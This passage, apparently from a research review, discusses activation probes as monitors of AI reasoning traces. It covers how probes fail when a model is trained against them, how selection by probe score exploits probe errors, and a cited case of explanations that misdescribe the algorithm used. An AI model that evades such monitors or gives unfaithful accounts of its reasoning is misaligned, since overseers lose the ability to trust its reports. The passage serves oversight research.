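A simple probe takes little computation to run, but it needs labelled examples of the behaviour and access to the model's activations, which outside users of commercial models usually lack. *A False Average* (2026) points out that a probe can fail if developers train the model against it. Using the probe's score to choose among candidates would also select for the probe's mistakes, as with a text monitor.

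A successful probe does not show that the trace is faithful or that the model used the information the probe found. In Ananthula and Kumarappan's code experiment, a classifier recovered the program's verdict from the activations behind the explanations 98.6 per cent of the time, even though the explanations described the wrong algorithms. Zhou and Tao found with their activation monitor that it also matters where in the text a probe measures. A developer would need to validate a probe on traces the search has selected, at the point in the text where the probe will run.
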